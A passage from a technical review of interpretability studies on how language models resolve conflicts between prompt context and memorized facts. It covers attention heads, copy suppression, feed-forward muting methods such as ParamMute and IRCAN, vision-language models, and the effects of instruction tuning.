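Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026) tested which properties of the model, the fact and the prompt favor the memory answer. They used 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, to retest a 2023 study by Qinan Yu and colleagues. The basic prompt states, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. They made 47,299 of these prompts by pairing 218 countries with other countries' capitals, and added prompts for five other kinds of fact.

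Larger models gave the memory answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and memory rate. This is partly because small models know less. The correlation was 0.81 for book authors, but GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the authors even without a false sentence. The correlations were only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which models above about 1.4 billion parameters mostly knew.

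The 2023 study had also found that models give the memorized answer more often when a country is frequently mentioned. This pattern was clear in 17 of the 31 models. Pythia-12B gave the memorized answer for 10.9% of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 74.5% of prompts about the most-mentioned tenth. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 11.4% and 9.3%. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion, so Qwen3 may have learned even the rare countries thoroughly. Another possible explanation is that the study's general word-frequency list doesn't match Qwen3's training data.

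The wording of the question mattered more than either factor. Qwen3-14B never gave the memory answer in the question-and-answer format but gave it 95% of the time when the last line began "Of course, the capital of". With the plain continuation "The capital of Poland is", the rate was 71%. That continuation repeats the wording of the false sentence exactly, which should help induction heads copy from it, so matching wording doesn't guarantee that the model copies.

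Other changes to the prompt also had large effects:

| Change to the prompt | Model | Context answers before | Context answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence appears twice | Seven Pythia models | 29–96% | 85–97% |
| Coherent passage replaces the false sentence (all six kinds of fact) | Qwen3-Base-8B | 39% | 97% |
| 128 tokens about plant biology follow the false sentence | Pythia-2.8B | 29% | 93% |
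| "is not London" replaces "is London" | Pythia-12B | 51% | 9% |
| "is not London" replaces "is London" | Pythia-160M | 96% | 97% |

The coherent passage raised the context-following rate in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. The biology text had no consistent effect, and it lowered the rate by 38.8 points in the base version of Ministral-3-3B. The smallest Pythia model answered "London" even when the prompt denied it, as expected if it copies words without regard to their meaning.

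Training after pretraining had no consistent effect either. It lowered the memory rate by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-trained Ministral-3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without its chat format and scored at most ten generated tokens, so these figures may not apply to ordinary conversations. Still, they make it hard to assign a model a fixed degree of reliance on its memory. In every model family, the logit lens showed the two answers separating decisively only in the second half of the network.

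### ParamMute: muting feed-forward layers

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, try to weaken the memory answer by switching off some of the later feed-forward layers. To choose the layers, they count a neuron as active when its response is above zero. The activation ratio Rˡ is the share of active neurons in layer l, averaged over the tokens of an answer. They compute the gap between unfaithful and faithful answers:

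ΔRˡ = mean Rˡ (unfaithful) − mean Rˡ (faithful)

If 30% of a layer's neurons are active in unfaithful answers and 27% in faithful ones, its gap is 0.03. Of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the eight with the largest gaps are selected. Layers with large gaps lie mostly 60% to 85% of the way through the network, a pattern that also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

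Huang and colleagues asked each question five times without the passage and kept the majority answer if it appeared at least three times. They labeled that answer unfaithful if two other language models agreed that it contradicted the passage. Since the passages were accurate, the gap is between wrong and right answers from memory. It doesn't directly show which layers become more active when a model ignores a passage it has been given.

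The muting itself multiplies the neurons' responses by a factor λ:

FFˡ(x) = λ Σᵤ f(x · kᵤ) wᵤ

At λ = 1 the layer works normally, and at λ = 0, the main setting, it adds nothing. Lowering λ made wrong answers from memory steadily less likely, which is causal evidence that these layers support those answers. The selected layers come later than the ones that enrich the subject's representation in GPT-2, so muting them may interfere more with how the model expresses a fact at the answer position than with the first stage of recall.

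With the layers muted, Huang and colleagues then train the model on 32,580 questions with passages. One part of the training objective rewards the correct answer when the passage is present. The other part is a penalty:

max(0, γ − log P(answer | question, passage) + log P(answer | question))

If the correct answer has a probability of 80% with the passage and 10% without it, the logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 2.1. The required margin γ rises from 1 to 5 during training, so this example incurs no penalty at first and a penalty of about 2.9 at the end. The model can reduce the penalty by raising the answer's probability with the passage or lowering it without the passage, so the training also discourages answers from memory.

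### How much of the gain comes from muting

Huang and colleagues tested the method on questions from six datasets where the model's answer from memory contradicted an accurate passage. They measured how well replies matched the passage's answer (context recall) and the answer from memory (memory recall).

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Context recall | Memory recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4 | 10.9 |
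| Muting only | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Muting and training | 69.5 | 6.2 |

Training or muting alone produces most of the improvement. After the training, muting adds less than 0.1 points of context recall and lowers memory recall by 0.8 points. The choice of layers matters somewhat. Muting eight random feed-forward layers instead gave a context recall of 67.7 and a memory recall of 7.2. Muting the bottom layers was much worse, with a context recall of 62.3.

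The gains look larger on ConFiQA, a set of questions with deliberately false passages, where ParamMute raised context recall from 22.5 to 69.8 and lowered memory recall from 31.2 to 8.6. But ordinary fine-tuning on questions with passages reached an average context recall of 67.1, and a variant that added counterfactual training passages reached 71.0, slightly above ParamMute. ParamMute had the lowest memory recall of the three. It also improved both measures in all nine models tested, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

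In 11 of the 50 errors that Huang and colleagues examined by hand, the model still gave its memorized answer, often a date, count or name. They then sampled five more answers to each of these 11 questions, and for eight of them the model repeated the same wrong answer all five times.

### What else the muted layers do

One objection to muting whole layers is that they do more than recall facts. The table compares the accuracy of muting and ordinary fine-tuning on tasks without a supporting passage. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and CoQA normally consists of questions about a text.

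| Version | GSM8K | GPQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.1 | 29.2 | 50.9 |
| ParamMute, layers off (λ = 0) | 9.9 | 27.9 | 45.6 |
| ParamMute, layers at half strength (λ = 0.5) | 54.4 | 28.8 | 52.3 |
| ParamMute, layers fully on (λ = 1) | 63.7 | 30.6 | 57.5 |

Huang and colleagues take the losses at λ = 0 as evidence that muting suppresses memorized knowledge. The collapse on GSM8K is hard to explain by lost knowledge alone, because school math problems include the quantities needed to solve them. The layers must also contribute to reasoning, unless arithmetic and solution methods count as memorized knowledge. The small loss on GPQA is weak evidence, since guessing among four options already gives 25%.

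A long calculation fails if any step fails, so general damage may account for part of the collapse, as it did when Wu and colleagues masked attention heads. Muting eight random feed-forward layers and testing the model on GSM8K would help separate the two explanations. The model can still do some reasoning over text after muting. On the ConFiQA questions that combine several facts, ParamMute scored 63.1 for context recall, compared with 61.4 for ordinary fine-tuning.

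Because turning the layers back on restores the math score, an application could mute them just for prompts that include a document. That wouldn't help with a financial report that the model has to both follow and calculate from. Running the layers at half strength is a possible compromise, though it still lowers the GSM8K score by about ten points. When Huang and colleagues muted ten layers instead of eight, context recall itself dropped sharply.

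### IRCAN: strengthening neurons that respond to the context

Feed-forward layers also contain neurons that favor the context answer. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, look for these neurons and strengthen them. They record each neuron's activation for the question alone, v₀, and for the question with its context, v₁. Then, with the context in the prompt, they move the activation from v₀ to v₁ in 20 small steps and measure how the probability P of the context answer responds. The neuron's score is

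(v₁ − v₀) × average of ∂P/∂v along the way

If the context raises a neuron's activation from 0.2 to 1.2 and the average slope is 0.05, the neuron's score is 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.05. A neuron scores low if the context doesn't change its activation or if the change doesn't affect the answer. They select up to 16 neurons that score highly across many examples and multiply those neurons' weights by a factor between 2 and 20. They choose the number of neurons and the factor using half of the test set, and report results on the other half.

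On MemoTrap, the set of sayings with unusual endings, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 56.1% in LLaMA-2-7B and from 20.3% to 47.8% in LLaMA-3-8B, but Gemma-2B gained only 1.5 points. Context-aware decoding reached 44.6% and 39.7% on the two LLaMA models, and combining the two methods reached 61.8% and 54.4%. Strengthening or erasing the same number of random neurons made little difference, so the gains depend on which neurons are chosen.

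Results varied more on multiple-choice questions whose context supports a wrong option. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat rose from 55.0% to 76.1% on one set, while LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct rose only from 57.4% to 57.9%. On the other set, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct gained 2.8 points with IRCAN and 12.9 with context-aware decoding. Shi, Jin and colleagues suggest that errors in the machine-written contexts made the relevant neurons harder to identify.

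Most of the neurons IRCAN finds are in the top layers. Other feed-forward neurons, called "entropy neurons", strongly affect how spread out the output probabilities are but only moderately affect the ranking of tokens. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues report that these neurons suppress copying from the context in several models and that ablating them considerably changes the output. Muting an entire layer can therefore remove both neurons that favor the context and neurons that favor memory.

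Targeting a few neurons reduces the side effects but doesn't eliminate them. With IRCAN, most scores across nine models and six general tests stayed within about two points of the originals. But on GSM8K, a math test, LLaMA-3-8B fell from 50.7% to 36.9% and LLaMA-2-13B fell from 23.1% to 12.4%. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct kept nearly all of its math accuracy but lost eight points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

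## How copying and recall compete when they disagree

On a conflict prompt, the heads that copy and the layers that recall add to the same logits, so the result depends partly on which side adds more. Researchers who traced the competition also found that some heads help the memorized answer by lowering the score of the context answer, and that the context can weaken recall long before the model reaches the position where it answers.

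### One head in Pythia

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for individual attention heads that favor one answer. Fouilhé and colleagues later retested part of this study. Its 62,992 prompts are of the same kind, such as a statement that the capital of Poland is London followed by a question asking for the capital.

Pythia's training text is public, so researchers could count how often each name appears in it. The models' answers depended on how often both the country and the false city were mentioned. The models repeated a false capital from the prompt more often when it was a rarely mentioned city such as Palikir than when it was Beijing. As model size increased, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the memorized answer became the more common one, first for the most-mentioned countries and then for rarer ones.

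To find the heads, they measured how much each head's output o adds to one city's logit relative to the other's:

o · u(London) − o · u(Warsaw)

Here u is a city's vector in the unembedding matrix. If a head adds 0.5 to London's logit and 2.0 to Warsaw's, the difference is −1.5, so the head favors the memory answer. Yu and colleagues computed this for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B on 200 prompts. They then multiplied the value vectors of the most promising heads by a factor α and kept the most effective memory head, in layer 15, and the most effective context head, in layer 19.

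On the full set of prompts, the model originally gave the context answer 26% of the time and the memory answer 43% of the time. Multiplying the memory head's output by α = −0.7 changed these rates to 86.2% and 4%. A negative factor reverses the head's output, which lowers Warsaw's logit more than switching the head off would. Strengthening the context head raised the rate of context answers by only 12 points.

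Intervening on the memory head also changed how replies began. The number that opened with "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 gave the context answer. Many of the original replies had named neither city and just repeated the country ("Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda"), so part of the gain came from replies that had not given the memory answer before the intervention. Once a reply repeats the opening of the false sentence, copying the rest is easy, but Yu and colleagues did not test whether this explains the effect.

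Getting the model to answer from memory was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the memory rate only from 43% to 50%, possibly because feed-forward layers hold much of the stored knowledge.

The head was also specific to geography. The researchers broke its weights down into the main directions along which it writes, and many of these corresponded to places and nationalities, such as "Italian" and "Naples". On CounterFact, which also covers other subjects, the same settings lowered both the context rate and the memory rate, and more replies matched neither answer. Another head, in layer 11, had a similar effect on capitals, though its weights showed no clear link to geography. Later methods such as PH3 and JuICE change groups of heads instead of a single one.

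### Heads that lower the false word's score

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts from CounterFact. A typical prompt reads "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", so the context answer is "Google" and the memory answer is "Apple". The paper tested two models on 10,000 prompts each. The memory answer won about 4% of the time in GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and 30% of the time in Pythia-6.9B.

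They first applied the logit lens at every layer and position of GPT-2 small. In the early layers, the true word's logit was highest at the subject ("iPhone"), where the first feed-forward layer raised its average from 0.90 to 1.93, and the false word's logit was highest at the false word's own position. In later layers, both logits were highest at the final position, where the model predicts the next word. There they grew from below 1 to about 15, and the false word's logit became clearly larger only after the fifth layer.

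Splitting the gap at the final position into contributions from each component showed that attention contributed more than the feed-forward layers, and that a few heads accounted for much of attention's share. Four heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly favored the false word. Two others, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10, favored the true word and together supplied about 70% of attention's contribution in that direction.

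Like the copying heads, these two heads attend mainly to "Google" rather than "iPhone", but they lower the logit of "Google", by 1.13 and 1.05 on average. They do not raise "Apple" more than other heads in their layers do. When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of memory answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%, so most of the few memory answers GPT-2 gave depended on this suppression.

They then strengthened the two heads by changing one attention weight in each:

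Aᵢⱼ → αAᵢⱼ

Here i is the final position and j is the position of the false word. The change comes after the softmax, so the head's other weights stay the same and the weights no longer sum to one. Suppose a head's entire effect of −1.13 on "Google" comes from position j. With α = 5, the effect becomes −5.65. Leaving aside normalization and later layers, the extra −4.52 makes "Google" about 92 times less likely relative to "Apple".

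Of the four values they tried, α = 5 worked best. With that setting, changing two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values and three of Pythia's 270,848 made the memory answer win about half the time in both models. This is a much larger shift toward memory than Yu and colleagues achieved, and it came from weakening the competing answer.

### Copy suppression

L10H7 does the same thing on ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had studied it on web pages and described its main function in three steps. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which already appears in the text. L10H7 then attends to the earlier "love" because it matches the prediction in the residual stream. Finally, L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which raises the probability of "war".

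To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, they removed everything from its direct output except copy suppression. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions, D(kept), with the change when they removed that output entirely, D(removed):

1 − D(kept) / D(removed)

If removing the whole output changes the predictions by 0.100, and keeping only copy suppression leaves a change of 0.023, then copy suppression explains 77% of the effect. The measured figure was 76.9%. Weaker examples of copy suppression occur in Pythia models.

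Copy suppression is also one cause of self-repair in ablation experiments. If L10H7 is removed, the unwanted prediction stays in the residual stream and L11H10 suppresses it more strongly, which is a good reason to ablate both, as Ortu and colleagues did. Removing copying heads causes a similar problem, because the suppressing heads then have less to suppress. In a task where GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right name, this effect accounted for 39% of the self-repair after McDougall and colleagues removed the main copying heads.

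Later work on the same kind of task suggests that suppression develops as a correction to copying. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models at successive points in training on sentences that mention one name twice and should end in the other. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a drink, the last word should be "Mary". Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name on only 31.7% of prompts, although its general predictions were improving. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses it still put less than 1% of its attention on the repetition. Transplanting the mature head's parameters into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the total improvement in the gap between the two names' logits, depending on model size. These sentences involve no stored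 facts, so the result concerns copying in general.

### Whether the heads suppress falsehoods or any copying

Ortu and colleagues' results fit two explanations. The attention heads L10H7 and L11H10 might suppress words that conflict with what the model has memorized. Or they might suppress any word the model is about to copy, which makes the true answer more likely here because the word to be copied in these prompts is always false.

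Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether the heads suppress copying or only falsehoods by putting the true word in the prompt, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make "Apple" less common if they suppress copying, but not if they suppress only falsehoods. The more the researchers strengthened the heads, the less common "Apple" became. At α = 10, both models gave the true word less than 70% of the time, and Pythia's wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

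The true word still held up better than the false one had, but copy suppression predicts this too, because memory also supports the true word. The test doesn't rule out a slight preference for suppressing falsehoods, but it shows that strengthening these heads can remove a correct answer. When Campregher and colleagues scaled random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 by factors of up to 10 on the original prompts, the model mostly kept giving the false word, so the original effect depended on which heads they scaled.

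In a second test, they checked where the true word comes from once the false one is weaker. The subject contains the answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, as in "Honda Aviator". At α = 10, GPT-2 gave the true word on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest, where 45% of its answers were neither the true word nor the false one. Much of the apparent recall was probably copying from another part of the prompt. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints, but on prompts without them, its memory rate rose only from about 30% to 40%.

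The heads' contributions also vary with the kind of answer. One head in Pythia-6.9B favors the false word when the answer is a place and the true word when it is a language. Its average contribution over the full dataset is close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it. In other experiments, some heads' roles changed with the type of conflict.

### Llama-3.1-8B and other prompts

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found a flaw in the original dataset. It was supposed to contain only facts that GPT-2 small could recall, but without the false sentence, the model ranked the true word first on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. When the researchers selected prompts that each model could answer, the main results for GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B still held.

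In Llama-3.1-8B, one head, L27H20, contributed far more to copying than any other, while support for the true word was spread over many heads. Switching off L27H20, or multiplying by five the relevant attention of the two heads that most supported the true word, raised the share of memory answers only from 15% to about 22%. Llama may distribute this work more widely. But about half of the final logits for both the copied word and the true word appeared in the last layer, so Dotsinski and colleagues suspected that the logit lens was missing part of the process.

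They also reworded the prompts for GPT-2 small. The table gives the share of memory answers among replies that contained one of the two expected words, before and after multiplying the attention weights in heads L10H7 and L11H10 by five.

| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| Starts with "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| Starts with "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
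| Starts with "Redefine" and ends with a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

In the last row, the prompt ends with "What company developed iPhone? Answer:" instead of repeating the false sentence. That change alone had about as much effect as strengthening the heads. The 94.0% leaves out more than 1,300 replies that gave neither word. If those replies are counted, the memory rate after the intervention was about 64%. The question set also contains somewhat different facts, so the comparison with the other rows is approximate.

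Campregher and colleagues got a similar result by rewording only the first sentence. With "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google", the memory rate in GPT-2 was 21.9% without any intervention, compared with 4.1% when the sentences matched. Exact repetition seems to favor copying in this small model, though Fouilhé and colleagues found a high memory rate in Qwen3-14B even when the wording repeated exactly.

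The effect of the intervention also depends on the subject of the prompt. Prompts about vehicles and electronics made up more than half of the original GPT-2 dataset, and their product names often contain the company's name. After the intervention, the memorized answer dominated only in these two categories and in one for internet and telecoms. Intervening on a fixed pair of heads is therefore a poor general way to control how much a model relies on its memory.

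### When the question shows a picture

The competition also occurs in models that process images. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) tested two such models on pictures that contradicted what they had memorized, such as one of a blue strawberry. Strengthening the heads that favor memory made both models rely more on what they had memorized. Of the 20 heads that most favored the picture, 13 in one model and 14 in the other were the same on a second dataset.

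Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, always gave the false statement as text and varied only whether the question named its subject or showed a picture of it. For example, the context might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and the question would then either name the tower or show it. They tested seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using only subjects that the model recognized and facts that it could recall from both the name and the picture. The table shows how often models gave the memory answer.

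| Model | Fact | Subject named | Subject pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Building's country | 2.2% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Building's country | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Artist | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Artist | 14.5% | 24.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Artist | 25.9% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Celebrity's birth year | 2.9% | 2.9% |

To find the cause, the researchers measured the models' preference as

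M = log P(memory answer) − log P(context answer)

and ablated five consecutive feed-forward layers at a time at the positions of the subject. With pictures, removing early or middle layers moved the preference strongly toward the context answer. With names, it had much less effect. Either the feed-forward layers always contribute less to recall for names, or something in the conflict prompt was already suppressing their contribution.

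To test this, they blocked attention from the subject in the question to the false statement. For names, the model's preference shifted sharply toward memory. They then repeated the block but restored the feed-forward outputs at the subject to their values from the unblocked run, and most of the shift disappeared. So when the question names the Eiffel Tower, attention to the earlier sentence changes what the feed-forward layers add at that name, and the model recalls less about the tower's real location. For pictures, neither the block nor the restoration made much difference.

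This suppression favors the context, whereas L10H7 and L11H10 favor memory. It also happens at the subject, before the information reaches the final position, so a list of direct contributions to the final logits would not reveal it. Paraselli and colleagues interpret the suppression as the model detecting a conflict. But their experiments used only false statements, and attention to a true statement might reduce recall in the same way.

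They attribute the difference to timing. A model needs several layers to turn a picture of the Eiffel Tower into a representation close to the one for its name, and by then the early feed-forward layers have already added the stored facts. To test this, they took the picture's activations from a later layer of a run without the false statement and inserted them at the first layer. Answers from memory fell to near the rate for names in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The effect was weaker in Ministral-3-8B, where inserting activations from very late layers also produced more answers that matched neither option.

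Written reasoning didn't reliably close the gap, even though the models were instructed to identify the subject first. Qwen's rate of memory answers was still 27 percentage points higher for pictures than for names, and Ministral's was 31 points higher. Gemma's gap narrowed to 16 points, but mainly because it gave more memory answers for names.

Putting a picture in the context had a clearer effect. When the false statement referred to "the entity pictured" and used the same picture as the question, all three models gave fewer answers from memory to picture questions, but more when the question used the name. A different photo of the same subject reduced memory answers less, so suppression seems to depend on how closely the two mentions match in the early layers.

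Gemma-3-27B, which had almost no gap, suppressed recall for both names and pictures. Model size alone doesn't explain this, because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model still had a gap for some facts. The mechanism may not apply to every kind of fact. Removing the same feed-forward layers did not move the models toward the context answer for birth years, where names and pictures gave similar results.

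## Heads that serve both sources, and how training sets the balance

The labels "context head" and "memory head" are most useful if a head keeps the same role from one prompt to the next. Li and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2b with questions about capital cities that the model could answer without any false text. They added one false sentence to the prompt (a substitution conflict), switched off one head at a time, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the context answer. They then switched off the top four on prompts with a whole false passage (a coherent conflict). The table shows the changes in probability.

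| Head switched off | Context answer, false sentence | Memory answer, false sentence | Context answer, false passage | Memory answer, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

If switching a head off makes the context answer more likely, the head was working against that answer. After one false sentence, all four heads therefore acted as memory heads. (Li and colleagues call them "context heads" because switching them off makes the context answer more likely.) After a false passage, the last two acted as context heads instead.

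One head can contribute to both the prompt's answer and the memorized one, and the prompt determines which contribution is larger. Li and colleagues call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory. It is possible because the head's weights stay the same while its attention, and the vectors it attends to, change with the prompt. For example, head L10H7 in GPT-2 performs copy suppression, which makes the model less likely to repeat a word from the prompt. This helps the memorized answer when the prompt contains a false word and hurts it when the prompt contains the true one.

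Whole layers also changed roles depending on the prompt. Switching off almost any layer made the memory answer less likely when the prompt had no false text and more likely after a false passage. Of Gemma's 26 layers, only one feed-forward layer and six attention layers held back the memory answer on all three kinds of prompt. General damage to the model may explain part of this, because the memory answer starts out likely without false text, where it can mostly only fall, and near zero after a false passage, where it can mostly only rise. But damage alone can't explain the results for single heads, since switching off two of the four made the context answer more likely even after a false passage.

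### Interventions that work against each other

If several heads each lower the probability of the memory answer, switching them all off should raise it more than switching off one. Li and colleagues tested this on coherent conflicts. They used a small part of the data to find the heads that raised this probability most when switched off, then tested them on the remaining prompts. The probability was 0.03 in the original model, 0.12 with the top head off and 0.24 with the top three off, but only 0.14 with the top ten off.

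Their explanation is that switching off an early head changes the input to later ones. A later head that favored the context answer in the intact model may then start to favor the memory answer, so switching it off too removes support for the memory answer. Their method, JuICE, therefore takes its corrections from a first run of the unmodified model. Switching off ten heads could also simply damage the model, and a comparison with switching off ten random heads would help rule this out.

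### A two-layer model that learns both tasks

To show how one head could come to serve both sources, Li and colleagues analyze a transformer with two layers, one attention head in each, and no feed-forward layers. It learns two tasks:

- **Factual recall.** A subject such as "France" appears among filler tokens, and the sequence ends with "is". The correct next token is the memorized answer, "Paris".
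- **Induction.** The token "is" appears early in the sequence, followed by a filler token such as "London", and the sequence ends with another "is". The correct next token is "London".

Each task has one correct answer. A conflict arises only when a sequence contains both "France" and "is London" before the final "is".

As with induction heads, the first layer records at the position of "London" that "is" came before it. The second layer's head needs two matrices. One determines where it attends from the final "is":

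W_KQ = C₁ φ′(is) φ(is)ᵀ + C₂ Σₛ φ(s) φ(is)ᵀ

Here φ(x) is the vector for token x, φ′(is) is the record that the first layer leaves after an "is", and s runs over the subjects. The other matrix determines what the head writes:

W_OV = C₃ Σₖ μ(k) φ(k)ᵀ + C₄ Σₛ μ(G(s)) φ(s)ᵀ

Here k runs over the filler tokens, μ(x) is the vector that raises the logit of x, and G(s) is the memorized answer for s. C₁ and C₂ are the attention scores of "London" and "France", C₃ is the strength of copying, and C₄ is the strength of recall. Each matrix is the sum of a term for copying and a term for recall, so the same head does both.

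After the softmax, the attention weights are proportional to exp(C₁) and exp(C₂). The logits are approximately

London: exp(C₁)·C₃ / Z  Paris: exp(C₂)·C₄ / Z

where Z is the same for both. The memory answer therefore wins when

exp(C₁)·C₃ < exp(C₂)·C₄

Suppose C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1 and C₃ = 1. The left side is e² ≈ 7.39. With C₄ = 2, the right side is 2e ≈ 5.44, and the model answers "London". With C₄ = 3, the right side is 3e ≈ 8.15, and the model answers "Paris". The head attends about 2.7 times as strongly to "London" as to "France" in both cases, so its attention alone wouldn't be enough to predict the answer. If "is London" appeared twice, the left side would double to 14.8, and the model would answer "London" even with C₄ = 3.

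The toy model also reproduces the problem with combined interventions. With a sequence of ten tokens and C₄ = 2, the model predicts "London". If the first head is removed, "London" is no longer marked as the token that followed "is", and the second head gives "Paris" a logit of 0.46 and "London" only 0.09. Switching off the second head as well makes the model's prediction random.

Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent can learn these two matrices from a starting point of zero, so ordinary training on two compatible tasks is enough to produce the conflict. But their setting is far from a real language model. A whole fact, such as "the capital of France", is a single token, and the model has no feed-forward layers, so the attention head has to store every fact. Answers given in the context come from a set of words that are never memorized answers, and both tasks end in the same token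 by design. The proof also assumes that the first layer is already perfect, that attention has no softmax and that all token vectors are exactly orthogonal.

The four coefficients are constants here, but Li and colleagues expect them to vary between prompts in practice. The inequality therefore explains how a conflict can arise, but it can't predict which answer Gemma will give.

### Context reliance during instruction tuning

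In the toy model, the coefficients depend on the mix of training examples. In real models, instruction tuning changes that mix by training the model on example requests and responses. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that this stage makes models follow the context more, but only at first, even though many of the requests come with a text to work from.

They tuned Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) and tested them on conflict prompts every 50 steps. The prompts included altered biographies, sayings with unusual endings, and fictional passages, such as one that credits Johannes Kepler with the *Iliad*. When they tuned Llama-2-7B on TULU, its context-following rate rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. On the fictional passages alone, the rate rose from 40% to almost 90%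 before falling. The average score on four standard benchmarks, including one for reading comprehension, kept rising throughout, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the decline.

The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training data once, which makes ordinary overfitting an unlikely cause. Telling the model to answer only from the text didn't prevent the decline. Goyal and colleagues then tested other explanations by changing the Alpaca data for Llama-2-7B:

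| Training data | Did context-following still decline? |
|---|---|
| Without the 5% of examples that name countries or capitals (tested on capitals) | Yes |
| Only the roughly 30% of examples that come with a text | Yes |
| Without the 25% of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the text | Barely |

The decline depended on whether the model needed the text to answer. It needs a passage about Emmy playing the violin to answer what instrument Emmy plays, but the same passage about Einstein adds little to what it has memorized. The first row suggests that the model was not just learning more facts about capitals, and the second suggests that a shortage of examples with texts was not the main cause either. The same filtering also prevented the decline when the model was trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

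The explanation depends on which examples still produce large errors. In this kind of training, an example pushes up the logit of its correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. In a made-up case, the model starts with p = 0.05 for Emmy's instrument and 0.80 for Einstein's. The pushes are 0.95 and 0.20, so Emmy's example dominates and the model learns to use the text. Once the probabilities reach 0.98 and 0.90, the pushes are 0.02 and 0.10, and Einstein's example dominates. The model can then reduce the remaining error by relying more on what it has memorized about Einstein, and this reliance on memory carries over to other questions.

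Goyal and colleagues prove this reversal for a transformer with one layer and one attention head, over two training steps at a suitable learning rate. Training examples without context push the model further toward memory. In Llama-2-7B, average attention to the context also rose and then fell, but they don't claim this caused the change in answers.

### Attempts to prevent the decline

Filtering out the examples that don't need their text worked best, but it lowered benchmark scores, and many instruction datasets don't separate the text from the request. So Goyal and colleagues also tried adding question-answering passages with swapped names. When these equaled 10% of the Alpaca data, the model followed altered biographies much more often but did no better on the sayings. Its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%, perhaps because the swapped passages discouraged answers that agree with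 memory, even when the text supports them. With TULU, the added passages made up only 1% of the data and brought little benefit and no clear loss.

They also trained only the query and key matrices, which determine where heads attend, so that the model would memorize fewer new facts. This helped on the fictional passages but not on the biographies or sayings, and it can reduce benchmark performance.

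Later work on training data found similar trade-offs. Lee, Yoon and colleagues report in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that tuning with supplied texts makes models attend to those texts more and depend less on memory. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3 models with more context improved their answers when the test prompt included a supporting text, but generally made them less accurate when the text was missing or wrong. These results compare different training sets, so they don't conflict with a rise and fall during a single training run.

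*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines a related reversal in small transformers trained from scratch, which first learn to use examples in the prompt and later switch to a strategy that relies more on their weights. The first strategy persisted when the example in the prompt exactly matched the one in the question.

### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

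Goyal and colleagues did their own tuning, while *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three publicly released base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The table shows how often the models followed the context on simple facts, most of them about which sport an athlete plays.

| Model | False sentence, base | False sentence, tuned | False passage, base | False passage, tuned |
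|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
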